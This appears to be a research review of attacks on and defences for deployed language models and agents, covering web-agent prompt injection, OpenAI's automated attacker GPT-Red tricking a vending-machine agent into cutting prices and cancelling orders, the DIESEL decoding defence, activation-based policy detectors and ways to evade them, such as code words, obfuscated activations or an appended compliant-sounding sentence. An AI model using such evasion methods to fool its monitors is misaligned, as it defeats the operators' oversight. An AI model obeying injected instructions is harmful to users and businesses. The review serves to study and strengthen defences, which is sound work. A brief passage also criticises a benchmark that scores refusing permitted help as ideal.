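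The scores do not measure how often models give bad advice in everyday use. Cohen and colleagues rewrote each scenario until three pilot models received mixed marks, so middling averages partly reflect the choice of questions. The scale also treats refusal as ideal. In one scenario, a user wants to remove the screen lock from a phone for a grandfather who struggles with it. An answer that explains how and mentions the risk scores only 2, though many people would prefer it to a refusal. The ranking of the models is more informative. The winner and one of the three judges are both Mistral Small models, but the judges' scores agreed closely, so any bias probably had little effect.

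Newer versions scored higher than older ones in 21 of 26 comparisons, but progress was uneven. Over three releases, Mistral Small's score fell from 2.58 to 2.27, then rose to 2.66. A company that tested the first release and updated to the second without retesting would have missed the drop.

### The case for testing before release

Shabtai and co-authors show in all three papers that a model can look safe in isolation, or do well on a knowledge test, and still fail in use. This is a reason to test the whole system under conditions of real use, though the three experiments support it to different degrees. *Mind the Web* provides the best support, because the failures it reports are severe and a developer could have found them with one fake web page. *LISAA* shows that a test can reveal a weakness that is very easy to fix in part. The effect in *FreakOut-LLM* is too small to worry most developers,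 but it could matter to a service that handles millions of conversations with distressed people.

None of these researchers states that developers have a duty to test before deployment. Kuznetsov and colleagues come closest, hoping that safety benchmarks for high-stakes uses will include emotional context. Cohen and colleagues mention that others could use their tool for automated red-teaming. Shapira and colleagues call for immediate attention and offer advice on secure development. Shabtai's support for testing before release is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because Shukla and colleagues included attacks on the application in their own procedure for hardening it.

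One objection is that tests on laboratory pages differ from live attacks. City-Explorer was the researchers' own site, and they knew what they would ask the agent to do there. On a real site, a moderator might delete the comment, or the agent might never load it. Tests also can't prove that a system is safe. If 20 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and even that limit applies only to attacks of the same kind, while a real attacker could try a different kind.

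### Web agents and automated red-teaming in 2026

The results in *Mind the Web* are also old, since the agents date from 2025. In *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues tested five open-source web-use agents, again including Browser Use, with the kinds of deception scammers use on people. In one example, a customer survey offers entry in a prize draw and asks for a bank card number. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. The researchers also reproduced some of them on real-world pages, which partly answers the objection about laboratory sites. But all five agents ran on GPT-4o, so the study does not show how agents with newer models would do.

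*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, provides better evidence on newer models. It automated the search for prompt injections by training an attacking model and several defending models against each other. The attacker may change one thing that a defender will read, such as a search result, and earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods, which then become training material for the defenders. The attacker can also test drafts on a defender and revise them, which a stranger posting a comment may not be able to do. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

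In scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection challenge, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human red-teamers had. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the challenge scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. On other difficult tests that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

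OpenAI built both the attacker and the defender, so these results deserve some caution. The challenge also used agents that call software functions rather than operate a browser. Even so, the success rates of 80 to 100% from 2025 probably no longer describe agents built on the best models, though people who run an open-source agent on an old model may still face them. A 4% rate still matters, because if a malicious comment on a popular page works on 4% of the agents that read it, about 40 of every 1,000 agents will be successfully attacked.

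Automation also makes it practical to test every release. Attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found against one model did not always work on others, so a fixed list of known attacks, like the database behind ATAG, is a poor guide to a new model. But an automated attacker searches only for the failures that its developers reward. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. A search for attacks would also miss failures that occur when nobody is attacking the model, such as readily explaining how to turn off the update reminders on a grandfather's phone.

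## Defences for deployed models and their limits

OpenAI could respond to GPT-Red's attacks by training GPT-5.6 on them. Most companies that deploy a language model did not build it and can't retrain it as easily, so they have to add protections outside the model or intervene while it runs. Shabtai and co-authors have built defences for such companies, mostly with Fujitsu, their partner in the joint centre in Beersheba. They have also built one for mobile networks, where the model under attack is not a language model.

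### DIESEL: re-ranking the next word

*DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024, with Elovici and Shabtai as the last two authors) argues that safety training is expensive and that jailbreaks still get past it. It also objects that filters mostly act after the model has written a harmful answer, replacing it with a stock refusal. In the paper's tests, RAIN, an earlier method that steers a model while it writes, made models take 9 to 23 times as long to answer.

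A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. DIESEL takes the five most probable tokens and re-ranks them. It adds each one to the answer so far and passes the result to a much smaller model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. DIESEL compares these numbers with those for a list of unwanted concepts, which the operator writes in ordinary words such as "Weapons" or "Phishing". A token's safety score, $\gamma$, is 1 minus the similarity between the extended answer and the nearest unwanted concept. The final score is

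$$S = P + \alpha \cdot d \cdot \gamma$$

where $P$ is the token's original probability, $\alpha$ is a fixed weight of 15, and $d$ is the gap between the highest and lowest safety scores among the candidates. DIESEL picks the token with the highest $S$. If no candidate has a safety score of at least 0.6, it stops and returns a refusal.

Suppose a jailbroken model has written "Here are detailed instructions on how to construct a". With three candidates instead of five, and invented numbers, $d$ is $0.75 - 0.40 = 0.35$:

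| Next token | Probability | Similarity to nearest unwanted concept | Safety score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bomb | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 + 15 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 3.00 |
| time | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 + 15 × 0.35 × 0.75 = 4.00 |
| kite | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.04 + 15 × 0.35 × 0.72 = 3.82 |

DIESEL makes the model write "time" where it would almost certainly have written "bomb". In one real example, Mistral then offered instructions for making a time machine from household items.

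The factor $d$ lets the model write normally when its candidates are about equally safe. The safest token gains $15d^2$ on the riskiest, which is only 0.15 if their safety scores differ by 0.1. If they differ by 0.26 or more, the gain exceeds 1 and the riskiest token can't outrank the safest, however probable it was.

Ganon and colleagues tried four published jailbreak methods on three small chat models and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was unsafe. The table shows the attack success rates without and with DIESEL.

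| Attack | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 93% → 22% | 88% → 24% | 91% → 35% |
| AutoDAN | 61% → 19% | 93% → 15% | 69% → 19% |
| DeepInception | 5% → 2% | 44% → 12% | 54% → 19% |
| GCG | 7% → 5% | 65% → 20% | 90% → 40% |

GCG adds a string of near-gibberish to the request. A simple filter that rejects improbable wording stopped every GCG attack, but it did nothing against Adaptive, where DIESEL helped most. An operator could sensibly run both the filter and DIESEL, which supports the authors' suggestion that DIESEL can serve as an added layer.

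They also offer DIESEL as a standalone safeguard, because it needs no training and works with any model that writes token by token. They tested this on versions of the models that other developers had tuned to stop refusing. Without a defence, every request they counted in the five most common categories of harm got an unsafe answer. With DIESEL, about 41% of those requests still got one on Llama 3. That is far too many for a public chatbot, so DIESEL looks much better suited to backing up another defence than to working alone.

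DIESEL made Llama 3 take 1.27 times as long to answer and the other two models about twice as long. The relative slowdown should shrink with larger chat models, because the small comparison model stays the same size. Scores on three tests of harmless questions fell by at most two percentage points, but two of those tests had only 50 questions, so a single answer changed the score by two points. The list of unwanted concepts includes "Virus", "Drugs" and "Sex", and a pharmacist's ordinary questions might be much closer to these concepts than general knowledge questions are.

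Ganon and colleagues also acknowledge that DIESEL can't take back a token, so a harmless beginning may lead to a sentence with no safe ending. They add that it handles vague concepts such as misinformation badly, because a false claim can read just like a true one.

The wording of the list also matters a great deal. In a separate test on Mistral, AutoDAN succeeded 80% of the time without DIESEL, 66% with a list based on OpenAI's moderation categories, and 20% with a list of 42 short terms. Combining all the lists reduced this to 8%. Ganon and colleagues conclude that non-experts can set up the defence because short, general terms work well. But a non-expert who chose the longer descriptions could not notice the difference without running the attacks.

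### Finding policy violations in a model's activations

Many of a company's rules are too specific for a list of concepts to capture. Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days. "You can get a refund after 20 days" and "You can get a refund after 40 days" are very similar sentences, but only the second breaks the rule.

Oren Rachmil of Fujitsu said in a June 2026 talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, that companies have many rules and keep changing them. He said fixed text patterns become unmanageable, classifiers need constant retraining, and using a second language model as a judge is slow and expensive.

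In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), including Shabtai and Elovici, use a language model's activations to detect policy violations. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and that the next layer uses. They treat a violation as an out-of-distribution input, meaning one whose activations differ from those of compliant answers.

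To measure the difference, the operator first records the activations for a set of compliant answers. Whitening then rescales them so that all directions have the same normal spread and none is correlated with another. The score is the distance from the average after this rescaling:

$$s = \lVert W(x-\mu) \rVert$$

Here $x$ is the new answer's activations, $\mu$ is the average for compliant answers, and $W$ does the rescaling. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags a violation.

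Suppose a model had two activations, with a normal spread of 10 for the first and 1 for the second. One answer is 10 away from the average on the first activation, and another is 5 away on the second. Whitening divides each deviation by that activation's normal spread, giving scores of 1 and 5, so the second answer is more suspicious. Without this scaling, the first answer would look more unusual.

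According to an unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, the method is "training-free" because nobody retrains the model, but the operator still needs a small set of examples labelled compliant or violating to choose the most informative layer and set the threshold. The summary gives a checking time of about 0.03 seconds per answer when the detector can read the activations of the model that wrote it, compared with 1.47 seconds for GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Users of a model available only through an online service can't see its activations, so they have to run a second model and read its activations instead, which takes about a second.

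Whitening's best result was an F1 of 86.0%, with Qwen2.5-7B on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations that may break a stated policy. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1%, and DynaGuard-8B, a specially trained detector, scored 73.1%. But whitening's performance depends heavily on the model, and with Mistral-7B it reached only 66.8%.

### What an F1 of 86% means

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that set off an alarm. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

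$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test set has 500 violations and 500 compliant answers. A detector catches 430 of the violations and wrongly flags 70 of the compliant answers. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 86%.

If a company ran the same detector on 10,000 answers, of which only 100 broke a rule, it would catch 86 of those but also flag 14% of the 9,900 compliant answers, or 1,386. Only 86 of the 1,472 alarms would be real, so precision would be about 6% and F1 about 11%, even though the detector's error rates are the same. The company could still use it to choose answers for a slower check, but blocking every flagged answer would mostly block compliant ones.

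### Whether the detector reads the policy

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without showing it the policies. On DynaBench, it separated violations from compliant cases with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can therefore do well on DynaBench without reading the policies, by learning which words tend to appear in violations.

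They then built a test that rules out this shortcut. Each item combines two rules with two situations. One rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. The company then deletes the data after 30 days in one situation and after 400 in the other. Each rule and each situation appears once in a violation and once in a compliant case, so a detector has to consider the rule and the situation together. Whitening scored 0.498, which is chance level.

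Some methods other than whitening also failed. Sadhu and colleagues' own activation-based detector scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and a guard model designed to read custom policies scored 0.535. A language model that had to answer at once scored 0.507, but the same model scored 0.849 on a sample of the items when it could reason step by step. Sadhu and colleagues consider whitening better suited to long conversations than to short cases like these, so the test may be somewhat unfair to it. Even so, a company whose rules depend on dates or amounts should probably use a slower judge that reasons step by step.

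### Rogue Cell: a dishonest operator

A defence for a mobile network can check for unusual measurements, much as whitening checks for unusual activations. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, including Elovici and Shabtai, 2025) examines a fault in how earlier researchers had defended O-RAN. They had considered malicious phones and applications but trusted the cells, the base stations that connect phones to the network. Several companies may now run cells in one network, and a company may earn more by serving more phones.

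In O-RAN, a model predicts the quality of service a phone would get from each nearby cell, and the network uses the predictions to assign phones to cells. In the attack, a dishonest operator trains a copy of this model and tries altered reports on it until a small change raises the predicted quality, for instance from "average" to "good". The operator then sends the altered reports to the real network.

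Aizikovich and colleagues ran the attack on a testbed that connected a simulated radio network of six cells and 50 moving phones to the O-RAN Software Community's real controller software. The cell sending false reports served 10.61 phones on average, compared with 4.27 when its reports were accurate. This is an increase of 148.5%, although they give it as 248.5%, which is the ratio of the two averages. A neighbouring cell's average fell from 14.34 phones to 8.21.

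Kapri and colleagues found that detectors designed for images leave models of tabular data exposed. A cell's report is a set of measurements, like a row in a table, so a network operator can't simply reuse a detector from another field. Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector called MARRS for these reports. For each cell, it learns to compress and reconstruct genuine reports, using a summary of the other cells' reports as well. A falsified report fits the learned patterns badly, so MARRS reconstructs it with a large error and raises an alarm.

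MARRS reached 99.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 97.8%. It caught every dishonest report, so all its errors were false alarms. Its precision was 95.8%, which implies that about 18% of the test reports were dishonest and that MARRS flagged about 1% of the honest ones. If only one report in 1,000 were dishonest, there would be roughly ten false alarms for every dishonest report caught. Aizikovich and colleagues partly solve this by checking several consecutive reports and raising an alarm only if most or all of them look wrong. This removed every false alarm in their test, though a stricter rule may also miss more attacks.

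### Fujitsu's scanner and guardrails

Companies often lack experts who can keep up with new attacks on language models. Fujitsu's *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails* describes a product meant to fill this gap. Fujitsu developed the scanner partly through joint research with Ben-Gurion University. According to Fujitsu's slides (2025), one AI component attacks the customer's model and another tests the results. The scanner then writes a report, which a defending component uses to generate rules for the guardrail. For example, if the scan finds that a certain kind of request gets dangerous instructions out of the model, the guardrail gets a rule to block such requests.

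Fujitsu says the scanner covers over 7,700 vulnerabilities. In Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025), an interview with its researchers, one of them mentions over 7,000 malicious prompts and 25 types of attack. The 7,700 figure therefore probably counts test prompts, many of them variations on the same weakness. According to the interview, the university worked on controlling access by role, so that a model doesn't reveal to a junior employee what only a manager may see. Fujitsu announced field trials with the AI company Cohere from December 2024. Neither the product page nor the interview gives the share of attacks the guardrail stops.

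Rules based on a vulnerability scan can only be as accurate as the scan. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Fujitsu researchers, not including Shabtai, compared four leading open-source scanners and found that they misjudged whether an attack had succeeded in up to 37% of cases. A product that turned such results into rules would block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through.

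That figure describes software from the second half of 2024. According to an OWASP (2025) talk description, Fujitsu had made a preliminary set of labelled examples by May 2025 to improve scanners' assessments, and its speakers argued that scanning was not enough without guardrails. Red-teaming has also moved from fixed lists of prompts to automated attackers such as GPT-Red.

Guardrails need testing with the model they protect. *NRT-Bench* (2026) reports attacks on AI agents acting as control-room operators. The same guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. One suggested reason is that the guardrails recognise formal requests for action, and Claude Haiku 4.5 more often put harmful steps in ordinary prose. That could explain why the guardrails failed to reduce successful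 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, but not why the success rate rose.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Defences often fail against attackers who know how they work and adapt to them. Shabtai and co-authors knew this, since their 2020 survey has a category for such attackers, "transparent-box", but none of the four defences seems to have been tested against one.

Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL only against public attacks. One of these, Adaptive, adapts to the chatbot under attack but was not designed to evade DIESEL. An attacker who knew about DIESEL might ask for the answer in code words, so that the text stays far from any unwanted concept. Ganon and colleagues accept that their work may inspire new attacks and plan to release their code to help red-teamers.

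None of the whitening experiments that Papernotes describes tested it against someone trying to evade it. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can get past detectors of this general kind by making a model behave harmfully while its activations look normal. A simpler method may also work. When Sadhu and colleagues added one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a text, their own activation-based detector missed 72.4% of the violations it had previously caught.

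Aizikovich and colleagues tested MARRS only against their own attack, in which the dishonest operator does not account for a detector. A patient operator could exaggerate less and still gain some phones. Operators could also lie while MARRS is still learning what honest reports look like. Shabtai, Kravchik and Biggio had poisoned detectors for industrial control systems in a similar way years earlier.

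Fujitsu does not describe testing its guardrails against an attacker who has seen the generated rules. Within the group's work on defences, Shukla and colleagues probably came closest to an adaptive test, using an automated attacker that kept revising its prompts after the patched O-RAN assistant refused them.
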